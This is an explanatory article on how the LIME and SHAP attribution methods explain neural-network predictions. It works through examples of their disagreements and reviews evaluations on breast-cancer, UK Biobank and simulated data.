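# LIME and SHAP explanations of neural networks: what tests on medical data show, and how far the results carry to other domains

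## How LIME and SHAP work, and what makes an explanation faithful

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain single predictions of machine-learning models. Both give each input feature, such as a blood pressure reading, a word in a clinical note or a patch of a scan, a number called an attribution, which represents the feature's share in the prediction. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and leave the model unchanged. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory.

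Medical researchers use both LIME and SHAP. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend the two methods for explaining why a particular patient received a particular prediction. They note that many regard SHAP as the gold standard for this.

Explanations are harder to check than predictions. A hospital can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient, but an explanation is a claim about the network, and there is no record to compare it with. Much of the research on LIME and SHAP is therefore about how to test explanations. Some tests measure whether an attribution matches how the network works, and others measure whether it looks right to a doctor. An explanation can do well on either kind of test and fail the other.

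### Why anyone wants a single prediction explained

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a score f(x). For a patient, the list may hold laboratory values, the pixels of a scan or a numerical coding of a note, and the score is often the estimated probability of a disease. The network computes the score through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. In a linear risk score, a reader can find each feature's effect in its coefficient. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a deep network has too many operations for this. A doctor who inspected every weight would still not know how the potassium level affected one patient's score.

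Accuracy on held-out patients is not enough for a doctor to judge a prediction about one patient, because it measures performance across a population. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trust in a model from trust in a prediction, and illustrate the second with a flu diagnosis. The model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows the headache has another cause can give the prediction less weight.

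Explanations can also reveal faults that don't show up in a model's test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that relies on the ID does well on test data from the same source and fails elsewhere, but a list of attributions with the ID near the top reveals the problem. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a risk model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because it didn't account for the aggressive care that asthma patients typically receive. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would describe that model correctly but would be a poor guide to treatment, because attributions describe the associations a model has learned, not the causes of illness.

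### LIME: a linear model fitted near one input

LIME treats the network as a black box. It needs only the ability to submit inputs and read off scores.

The method begins by rewriting the input in terms that a person can follow, as a string x′ of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry marks whether a word is present, whatever coding the network itself uses. For an image, each entry stands for a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring and similar pixels: 1 leaves the patch alone and 0 greys it out. LIME then makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, by choosing at random how many entries to keep and which ones. It submits each perturbation z to the network and records the score f(z). Each perturbation also gets a weight that depends on its distance from the original:

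$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is a distance (cosine for text, Euclidean for images), and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. Finally, LIME fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the recorded scores, giving closer perturbations more weight. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

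$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

G is the class of simple models from which LIME chooses g. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly g reproduces the network's scores near x, and z′ is the string of ones and zeros that encodes the perturbation z. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the original work it is a hard limit K on the number of features with non-zero weight, because people can't take in an explanation with hundreds of entries. An exact search under that limit is intractable, so LIME first picks K features with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

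The user chooses the kernel width, the number of perturbations, K, and what "switching off" a feature means. The choice of how many perturbations to use depends partly on computing time. In 2016, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 perturbations, while explaining an image classification by Google's Inception network took around ten minutes. Because LIME draws its perturbations at random, a rerun can return different attributions, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this kind of uncertainty.

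Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, ones and zeros can't represent some behaviour. If a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of which patches are present or absent can't convey that. Second, if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model approximates it well there. For the second problem, they suggest measuring how well the linear model g reproduces the network's scores on the perturbations and showing the user the result. This measure is surrogate fidelity, which recurs throughout the medical studies.

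### SHAP: dividing a gap among the features

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Suppose a company's profit depends on which employees turn up, in a way that involves teamwork, and the owner wants to credit each employee fairly. Lloyd Shapley's answer in 1953 was to let the employees arrive in every possible order, note how much the profit rises when employee i walks in, and average that rise over all orders. For a model with M features the Shapley value of feature i is

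$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where F is the set of all features, S runs over the subsets without i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of one shape, which they called additive:

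$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

In SHAP, φ₀ is the reference output, the score with no feature known, and the attributions add up to the difference between it and the prediction. In a clinical example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which gives the 5-point difference.

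Lundberg and Lee then proved that, among additive explanations, only the Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution doesn't fall. With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy or consistency.

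The theorem proves that SHAP gives the only answer with those properties for a given v. It is often read as a proof that SHAP gives the right answer, but the answer depends on v, which is difficult to define. A network that takes twelve laboratory values cannot run on seven, so SHAP fills in the missing values from background data, a set of reference inputs that is usually a sample of the training data. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in the approach, and they cite earlier work that counted at least four different "Shapley values" for the same model.

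Chen and colleagues use a linear model to show how much attributions depend on the reference. The model uses height, weight and gender, and the reference sets all three to 0. If the data set codes male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If it codes male as 1, and the model is rewritten so that every prediction stays the same, his gender gets −10, because the 0 in the reference now means female. Using a range of real people as background data avoids this problem, but the attributions still depend on which people are chosen. An old man's predicted mortality risk is high largely because of his age when he is compared with all patients, but other features must account for it when he is compared with other old men.

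### The estimators behind the name SHAP

The Shapley formula sums over every subset of features. With 20 features there are about a million subsets and with 30 about a billion, so most SHAP software estimates Shapley values. Chen and colleagues count 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley-based explanations. Four families of algorithms matter for the medical literature.

Kernel SHAP works on any model, and it is close kin to LIME. It switches features on and off, queries the model and fits a weighted linear regression, with background data in the places of the absent features. The difference lies in the weights. Where LIME uses closeness to the input, Kernel SHAP gives a perturbation that keeps |z′| of the M features the weight

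$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

and drops the penalty Ω. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights and all subsets included, the regression returns the Shapley values exactly. The weights look odd beside LIME's. With five features, a perturbation that keeps four of them gets 0.2, and so does one that keeps a single feature; those that keep two or three get about 0.07. A nearly empty input counts as much as a nearly complete one. The two extremes, all features on and all off, get infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass through the prediction and the reference output. LIME describes the neighbourhood of the patient, while SHAP describes the whole way from the reference to the patient.

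Expected gradients, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, suits networks in which software can compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a feature changes. It builds on an earlier method, integrated gradients, which draws a straight line from one reference input to the patient and averages the gradient along the line. The choice of that one reference is awkward: with a black image as the reference, black pixels can never receive credit. Expected gradients averages over many references x′ from the background data D:

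$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Sarpong and Commey list the same formula under the name GradientSHAP. Its result does not always equal the Shapley value. For the function ab² at a = b = 1, with a reference of zero, the Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature, but averaging the gradient along the line gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b.

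Deep SHAP also uses the network's inner structure. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), it attributes the difference between the prediction and the average output on background data to the features without evaluating subsets of them one by one. It solves the credit problem for each small component of the network, where it is easy to solve, and uses a chain rule to pass the results back from the score to the inputs. This chaining treats the non-linear parts as if they were linear, which makes Deep SHAP fast but introduces an error that more computation cannot remove.

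*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which uses the branching structure of decision trees to calculate SHAP values quickly. It works on single trees and collections of them, but not on neural networks. Medical papers often compare a neural network with a tree model and report "SHAP values" for both, but TreeSHAP can only have produced the tree model's values.

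| Estimator | Runs on | Source of values for absent features | Random variation between runs | Other approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | any model | background data, regardless of the features kept | yes | shrinks as the number of sampled subsets grows |
| Expected gradients | models with gradients | blends of the input and background data | yes | averages gradients along lines instead of comparing subsets |
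| Deep SHAP | neural networks | background data, regardless of the features kept | none once the background data are fixed | treats non-linear parts as linear |
| TreeSHAP with background data | tree models | background data, regardless of the features kept | none once the background data are fixed | none |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | tree models | shares of training cases in each branch | none | rough estimate of a conditional average |

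The last row is the default when the user supplies no background data, so *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) puts Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP in different classes. Kernel SHAP draws values for absent features without regard to the features it has kept, while TreeSHAP estimates the average output given the kept features. When features depend on each other, the two methods can give different values even for the same model and patient, so a difference between a network's SHAP values and a random forest's may come from the estimators.

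### One model, two correct answers

A model with two features is enough to set LIME and SHAP against each other. Let a and b record whether a patient has each of two findings, and let the risk score be

f = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.3ab

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.3 only when both findings are present. The patient has both, so the score is 0.7. The reference is a patient with neither, who scores 0.1, so the difference to explain is 0.6.

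SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which a and b can be added. Adding a first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a rise of 0.2. Adding it second raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7, a rise of 0.5. The average, 0.35, is the attribution for a. For b the two rises are 0.1 and 0.4, so its attribution is 0.25. The attributions must sum to the total rise from 0.1 to 0.7, which is 0.6, and they do. Each feature receives half of the interaction.

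If LIME's kernel is narrow enough, only the three nearest points count: the patient herself, the patient without a, and the patient without b. A linear model in two features fits these three points exactly. Removing a lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.2, so a gets 0.5. Removing b lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3, so b gets 0.4. These sum to 0.9, which is more than the whole gap, because LIME credits each feature with the full interaction. The fitted model's intercept is −0.2.

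| a | b | Model's score | SHAP's additive form | LIME's linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

SHAP divides the difference in score between this patient and one with neither finding into a share for each finding, while LIME estimates how the score would change if this patient lost one finding. Both results are correct by their own definitions, so "the importance of a" has no single value.

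For the same model and patient, the value LIME gives a depends on the kernel width σ, which many users leave at its default. If LIME uses each of the four points once, with squared distance equal to the number of findings removed, the value is 0.5 − 0.3/(1 + q), where q = exp(1/σ²). As the kernel widens, q approaches 1 and the value approaches 0.35, the same as SHAP's. A width of σ = 1 gives 0.42, and narrower kernels bring the value closer to 0.5.

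The reference affects SHAP in a similar way. Sarpong and Commey work through the pure interaction ab. If both features are zero in the reference, each gets 1/2. If the reference already has a, then a gets 0 and b gets 1, because only b differs from the reference. They describe this as disagreement without error. A further problem arises if a and b are findings that nearly always occur together, because patients with only one of them are very rare.

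SHAP accounts for the 0.3 interaction in this example by splitting it between the two features. The common caution that SHAP assumes features contribute independently, which Padmanabhan and colleagues list among its limitations, is therefore too strong if taken literally. Estimators such as Kernel SHAP do assume independence, but the assumption concerns the values that stand in for absent features. However, the SHAP values don't show the reader that there was an interaction. A model without one, 0.1 + 0.35a + 0.25b, would produce exactly the same values for this patient.

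### What the tests measure

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert expects, regardless of what the model does. Sarpong and Commey credit the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that researchers studying language models often confuse the two.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and behind no husky, and it learned to detect snow. When it classed one husky as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snowy background. This correctly showed what the classifier was using, even though snow is an implausible basis for recognising a wolf. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students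 with machine-learning training. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanation was useful because its implausible highlight revealed the classifier's flaw. If the researchers had judged explanation methods by how sensible the highlighted region seemed, they would have rated this one poorly.

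Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with a study of human judgement. Thirty people on Amazon's crowd-work site divided credit for a sickness score, which was 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1. A linear fit to the three nearest points would give each −3, because adding the second symptom lowers the score from 5 to 2. The human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence about how people like to share credit when they know the rules, not about whether SHAP describes a large network well. The −3 is also a valid description of the cough's effect, since the patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 without it.

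Surrogate fidelity is how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the network's outputs near one input. It is narrower than faithfulness and applies only to LIME. In the two-finding example, the linear model matches the network exactly on the three points that counted. On the fourth, the patient with neither finding, it returns −0.2, an impossible risk, against a true score of 0.1. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the kernel width and the set of perturbations used to compute it. High fidelity also shows only that the linear model tracks the network on artificial inputs, some of which may not resemble any patient.

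A broader measure, called infidelity, applies a similar check to any attribution method. It is the average squared difference, over many perturbations, between the change in output that the attributions imply and the change that occurs. Here too, the choice of perturbations can change which method scores better, even when the model and both explanations stay the same. If the test removes one finding at a time from the example patient, LIME's error is 0 and SHAP's is 0.0225. If it removes a, b or both with equal probability, LIME's error rises to 0.03 and SHAP's falls to 0.015.

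Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method is rerun or the input is slightly altered. For altered inputs, the usual measure is the largest change in the attributions within a small radius around the patient's data. A poor method can still be stable, since one that returned the same attributions for every patient would be perfectly stable. Guided backpropagation, a way of drawing heat maps for image networks, comes close to this. Sarpong and Commey report that it produces largely the same picture after researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones. When an explanation changes on a rerun with the same input, the method is the cause. But when it changes because the input was slightly altered, the network itself may behave differently on the two inputs, and then a faithful explanation has to change too. Such changes are to be expected near a decision boundary,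 where Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be unstable.

### The deletion test

The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation identifies as important, because removing them should change the network's output if the explanation is right. The tester ranks the features by attribution, then removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and queries the network after each removal. A steep fall in the score counts in favour of the explanation. The tester usually summarises the curve of scores by the area under it and compares it with the curve for a random order. An insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-ranked features first.

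Lundberg and Lee ran a version of this test on handwritten digits. They erased the 20% of pixels that each method ranked as most useful to erase for turning an 8 into a 3, then measured how far the network's output shifted toward 3 over 20 images. They interpreted the results as support for the methods that estimate Shapley values more accurately. The main advantage of such a test is that it doesn't depend on human opinion.

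However, the test depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the findings, so it cannot distinguish explanations that give the same order but different values. In the two-finding example, SHAP and LIME disagree on every number but both rank a first. Removing a lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.2, and removing b as well lowers it to 0.1, so both explanations produce the same curve.

Redundant features cause a worse problem. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two findings is present. For a patient with both, removing one leaves the score at 1, so at the first step of the test that finding appears not to matter, even though the model uses only these two findings. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a competing method that removed one feature at a time did much worse than LIME on decision trees, because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction.

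How a test removes a feature depends on the form of the data. A tester can grey out part of an image or drop a word from a note, but every cell in a table of laboratory values needs a number. Erion and colleagues ran 18 versions of such tests on synthetic data. They varied whether the test kept or removed the top features, whether it ranked them by positive, negative or absolute attribution, and whether it replaced removed values with the mean, with values resampled from the data or with imputed ones. Expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of the 18, usually by a small margin, and both did far better than plain gradients on most of them. That consistency is reassuring, but when a study reports only one version, the reader can't tell whether the others would have given the same result.

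A scan with grey squares in it is also unlike anything in the training data. If the score drops, the network may have lost information it relied on, or the unfamiliar image may have caused the drop. One remedy is to remove the features from the whole data set, train a new network on the result and measure how much less accurate it is. The altered images are then no longer unfamiliar, but retraining takes a lot of computing, and it tests a different network, which may have learned to use the features that remained.

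### Why there is no answer key

A diagnostic network's predictions can be checked against labels, such as a biopsy result or a later admission. Sarpong and Commey state that attributions have no such ground truth, partly because "contribution" has no single definition. In the two-finding example, the model is fully known, yet the question of how much finding *a* contributed still has several answers. Better access to a network's internals would not reduce the number of answers. Sarpong and Commey also cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a certain small set of reasonable requirements all at once.

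Once a researcher has picked a definition, each input has an exact Shapley value, but calculating it requires a sum over subsets of the inputs, and a network with hundreds of inputs has too many subsets to compute. Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP approximate the value, and comparing their results shows only whether the approximations agree, not whether either is accurate.

A study can measure how much of an explanation's highlighted area falls inside a radiologist's outline of a tumour, but the outline marks where the disease is, and the network may have based its score on something else in the image. In that case, an explanation that matches the outline perfectly is plausible but unfaithful, and one that highlights an area outside it may reveal a real fault in the network. Overlap can distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones only if there is independent evidence of what the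 network uses.

Researchers can get such evidence by building the model themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of simple classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, on reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them to at most ten features for any one review. They could then see which features each model used and count how many of them each explanation recovered. LIME found more than 90% on both data sets. The count ignores the sizes of the attributions. The decision trees are the harder test, because logistic regression is very close to LIME's own linear form. Neither classifier was a neural network, and a model built to rely on a few known words may not resemble one trained on hospital records.

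## A breast cancer network explained by both methods

Sathyan, Weinberg and Cohen (2022), in *Interpretable AI for bio-medical applications*, used LIME and SHAP to explain a neural network that diagnoses breast cancer. They trained the network on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data sets. The data set has 569 cases, each with a diagnosis of benign or malignant and 30 features that describe cell nuclei in a sample from the breast mass. The features come from ten measurements: radius, texture (how much the grey levels vary), perimeter, area, smoothness, compactness, concavity (how deep the dents in the outline are), concave points (how many dents there are), symmetry and fractal dimension. Each measurement has three features: the mean, the standard deviation and the "worst" value, which is the mean of the three largest.

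The network passes the 30 features through three hidden layers and returns two probabilities, one for benign and one for malignant. The researchers trained it on a random 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. It classified 97% of the test cases correctly, making three or four errors in about 114 cases. The highest accuracy they cite from earlier work on this data set is 98.6%.

### The top features and what their overlap shows

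Sathyan and colleagues present LIME's output for two test patients. For the patient the network classified as malignant, the largest attributions were for worst texture (0.28), worst concave points (0.22) and worst smoothness (0.18). A few other features had smaller attributions towards benign. For the patient the network classified as benign, the largest attributions were for worst radius, mean concavity and worst perimeter, at 0.1 each.

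Sathyan and colleagues used SHAP to summarise the whole test set, ranking the features by their average absolute attribution. Low values of worst radius, worst concave points and worst texture pushed the prediction towards benign, and high values pushed it towards malignant. The "worst" versions of the measurements generally mattered more than the others. All six features at the top of LIME's two lists had the same direction in the SHAP plot as in LIME. The researchers take this kind of overlap as a reason for more confidence, because the two tools work independently.

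The overlap is weak evidence that either explanation is faithful. The LIME results cover two patients and the SHAP plot covers the whole test set, so comparing them doesn't show how much the methods disagree about any one patient. The overlap is also mainly in the direction of each effect. The data set defines its features so that higher values indicate malignancy, as the researchers note, so almost any accurate model would show those directions.

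The network may also be an easy case. When the researchers plotted SHAP's attributions for mean texture against mean texture itself, the points fell in a straight line. A linear model produces this pattern, and LIME and SHAP agree on the direction of every feature in such a model. Their agreement here may not carry over to networks with strong interactions between features. The tools are also not fully independent, since both query the same network, usually on altered inputs, and can share the errors that this causes.

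The researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the network. They reported no deletion test, no figure for surrogate fidelity and no check of whether LIME returns the same list when rerun. They did find the explanations consistent with expert knowledge of malignant masses, but that only tests whether the explanations are plausible. A deletion test on the two patients would have been simple to add.

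### Altered copies that match no real tumour

Sathyan and colleagues describe SHAP as training a separate model for every subset of the features, but SHAP software normally uses the single trained network and fills in the absent features from background data. Filling them in this way is a problem for the Wisconsin data because many of the features depend on each other.

Radius, perimeter and area are the clearest example, because all three measure size. A round nucleus with a radius of 10 has a perimeter of about 63 and an area of about 314, while one with a radius of 20 has an area of about 1,257. Suppose SHAP is explaining the prediction for a patient with small nuclei, and gives the network that patient's perimeter of 63 with an area of 1,257 from a background patient with large nuclei. No such nucleus can exist, because an outline of length 63 can enclose an area of at most about 316.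 The table records averages over many nuclei, so the limit is slightly looser, but an average area four times the limit would need an extremely uneven sample.

LIME has the same problem when it alters a table's features independently, and so does a deletion test that replaces one measurement but not its near-duplicates.

The network returns a score for an impossible nucleus, but nothing in its training determined what that score should be. Its 97% accuracy doesn't show whether such a score is reliable, because the test cases were all real patients. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for calculating Shapley values with dependent features, the model's output for such inputs has little practical relevance, and including it can lead to misleading conclusions.

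Correlation also makes correct attributions harder to interpret. LIME gave worst radius and worst perimeter attributions of 0.1 each for the benign patient. A doctor could take these for two separate findings in favour of a benign mass, when they are almost the same measurement. If training had happened to put all the weight on radius, perimeter could have disappeared from the explanation even though the biology was the same and the predictions were much the same.

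### A feature and its exact duplicate

A model with two features shows how the treatment of absent values determines which feature gets the credit. Suppose x₂ always equals x₁, and the model's score is x₁, so the model never uses x₂. Both features average 0 across all patients, and the patient in question has a value of 1 for both, so the explanation has to account for a score 1 above the average.

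Marginal SHAP, which includes Kernel SHAP, fills in an absent feature without regard to the values of the kept features, while conditional SHAP uses values that fit them. They differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is absent. Marginal SHAP then draws x₁ from all patients, which gives an average score of 0. Conditional SHAP sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ = 1, so the score is 1.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
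|---|---|---|
| Score with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only x₂ known | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution for x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attribution for x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

Under marginal SHAP, x₁ raises the score by 1 whether it becomes known first or second. Under conditional SHAP, whichever feature becomes known first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's average contribution is 0.5.

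Exact duplicates are rare, but weaker correlations have a similar effect. If the features are jointly normal with equal spread and a correlation of ρ, conditional SHAP attributes 1 − ρ/2 to x₁ and ρ/2 to x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ receives 0.45 even though the model doesn't use it. With no correlation, x₂ receives nothing and the two versions of SHAP agree.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but approximated it with marginal replacement. Chen and colleagues call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", and papers use both pairs of names.

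### The case for each version

The main argument for marginal SHAP is that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero credit. When they included BMI among the features to be explained, conditional SHAP gave it credit and lowered the shares of the others, because BMI is correlated with features the model does use. That result would mislead someone checking which inputs the model relies on.

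The same group ran a second experiment on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and changed as many as ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal SHAP. They conclude that marginal SHAP is the better choice for an applicant who wants to know what to change.

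However, the design of this test favours marginal SHAP. For a linear model with coefficients β and feature averages μ, the marginal attribution is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the score falls when feature i is set to its average. In logistic regression this holds for the log odds, the scale on which Chen and colleagues measured the change. A test that replaces features with their averages therefore has to rank marginal SHAP first. The result confirms that marginal SHAP answers this question, but gives little indication of how it would do on a neural network.

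Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also prefers the marginal version. He argues that the two versions differ because they make different assumptions in place of missing causal information, and concludes that the conditional version is unsound from a causal perspective.

The argument for conditional SHAP starts from marginal SHAP's use of impossible inputs. As long as x₂ equals x₁, a second model with the score 6x₁ − 5x₂ gives every patient the same score as the first, so no test on real patients could tell the two apart. Marginal SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 6 and x₂ one of −5 in the second model. These numbers correctly describe how that model would respond if x₁ and x₂ differed, but they never do. Conditional SHAP gives 0.5 to each feature in both models.

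Conditional SHAP can also do better when the goal is to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, though both did better than chance. Conditional SHAP helped because it shares credit among correlated genes, including true causes that the model had dropped.

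Marginal SHAP recovered about as many of the genes as conditional SHAP when it was applied to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. Even those calculations relied on a linear model and the assumption that the features were normally distributed. For a neural network, conditional SHAP needs an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the attributions.

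Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". For an audit of a diagnostic network, marginal SHAP fits the definition of faithfulness better, because it gives credit only to features that can change the output. However, it also counts the network's responses to combinations of values that no patient could have. When features are as closely related as radius, perimeter and area, one way to avoid this is to switch them on and off as a group and report a single attribution for size. In the two-feature example, the pair gets an attribution of 1 for both models under both versions of SHAP.

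### The same patients, different models

Hospitals could also train many different models on the same table. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, tested how much the choice of model matters with data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a support vector machine to identify people who had had a heart attack from ten features, many of them correlated. The four models, none of which was a neural network, had similar accuracy.

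The researchers report that SHAP gave the same top three features for all four models, while the order of the other seven varied widely. But they also report that BMI came third for the boosted trees, seventh for the support vector machine and last for the other two models, so the top three cannot have been the same for all four.

The LIME analysis covered only one person, and here even the directions of the effects differed between models. Alcohol consumption pushed the prediction towards a heart attack in the logistic regression and the support vector machine, and away from it in the two tree-based models. BMI pushed towards a heart attack only in the boosted trees. LIME could still be right about each model, since the four models can use alcohol consumption differently. But a doctor who saw only one of these explanations would have learned about that model rather than about the patient's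 heart.

Salih and colleagues repeated the SHAP comparison outside medicine, on a survey of 500 airline passengers with 22 features. The top feature was in-flight wifi for the boosted trees, online boarding for the decision tree, and travel class for the other two. The boosted trees were 91% accurate and the others between 84% and 86%, so some of the variation in top features may reflect how well each model had learned the task.

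They attribute part of the problem to collinearity, which means that features carry overlapping information. A feature strongly associated with the outcome can still get a low attribution because another feature gives the model the same information. A LIME coefficient has a related weakness because it describes the effect of changing one feature alone, and correlated features rarely change one at a time.

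Salih and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to remove the top feature, retrain the model, see how far the order of the remaining features shifts, and repeat. On the airline data, the boosted trees had the most stable order and the decision tree the least. This helps in deciding which model's ranking to report, but it doesn't test whether the explanation of the original model was faithful, because each round of retraining produces a new model. They also warn that LIME and SHAP can give misleading explanations of some biased models that hide the bias.

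### Why an attribution is not a risk factor

It is easy to conclude that a disease depends on a feature because the network's prediction does. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% made the same kind of inference, treating the explanations as evidence about the real outcome, such as what makes customers leave. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

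They then tested whether the step is safe. They simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they had written, so they knew how every feature affected the outcome. The data sets varied in the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the complexity of the formula. For each data set, they tuned several types of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, and explained the best one. They measured how often an attribution moved in the same direction as the true outcome when a feature changed. They also compared the ranking of the features with the ranking the same method gave when applied to the true formula.

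Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both did badly on some data sets. In the worst cases, LIME's score for direction fell to about 0.5, no better than chance. SHAP's rank correlation also fell to about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. A researcher with real data doesn't know the true formula, so they can't tell whether the methods have done badly on it.

Accurate predictions were necessary for good results but did not guarantee them. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each data set, which were all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and found that some features ranked very differently from model to model. In one data set, a feature ranked first in one model and 11th out of 20 in another. Correlation between features was the main property of the data that made the explanations less reliable. That finding is not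 specific to business, and the Wisconsin table has many correlated features.

When explanations of equally accurate models agreed more on the ranking of features, that ranking was closer to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was a much weaker guide to whether the directions were right. Averaging SHAP's attributions over the ten models improved the directions somewhat, but the bad cases remained.

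Wang and colleagues criticise the claim that a positive SHAP value means the feature promotes the outcome. In the linear formula above, the sign depends on both the coefficient and whether the patient's value is above or below average. If a larger radius raises the predicted risk, a patient with a below-average radius gets a negative attribution for it. Wang and colleagues also criticise the advice to choose features with a positive average SHAP value. In a linear model, every feature's marginal attributions average exactly zero over the background data, whatever the feature's effect.

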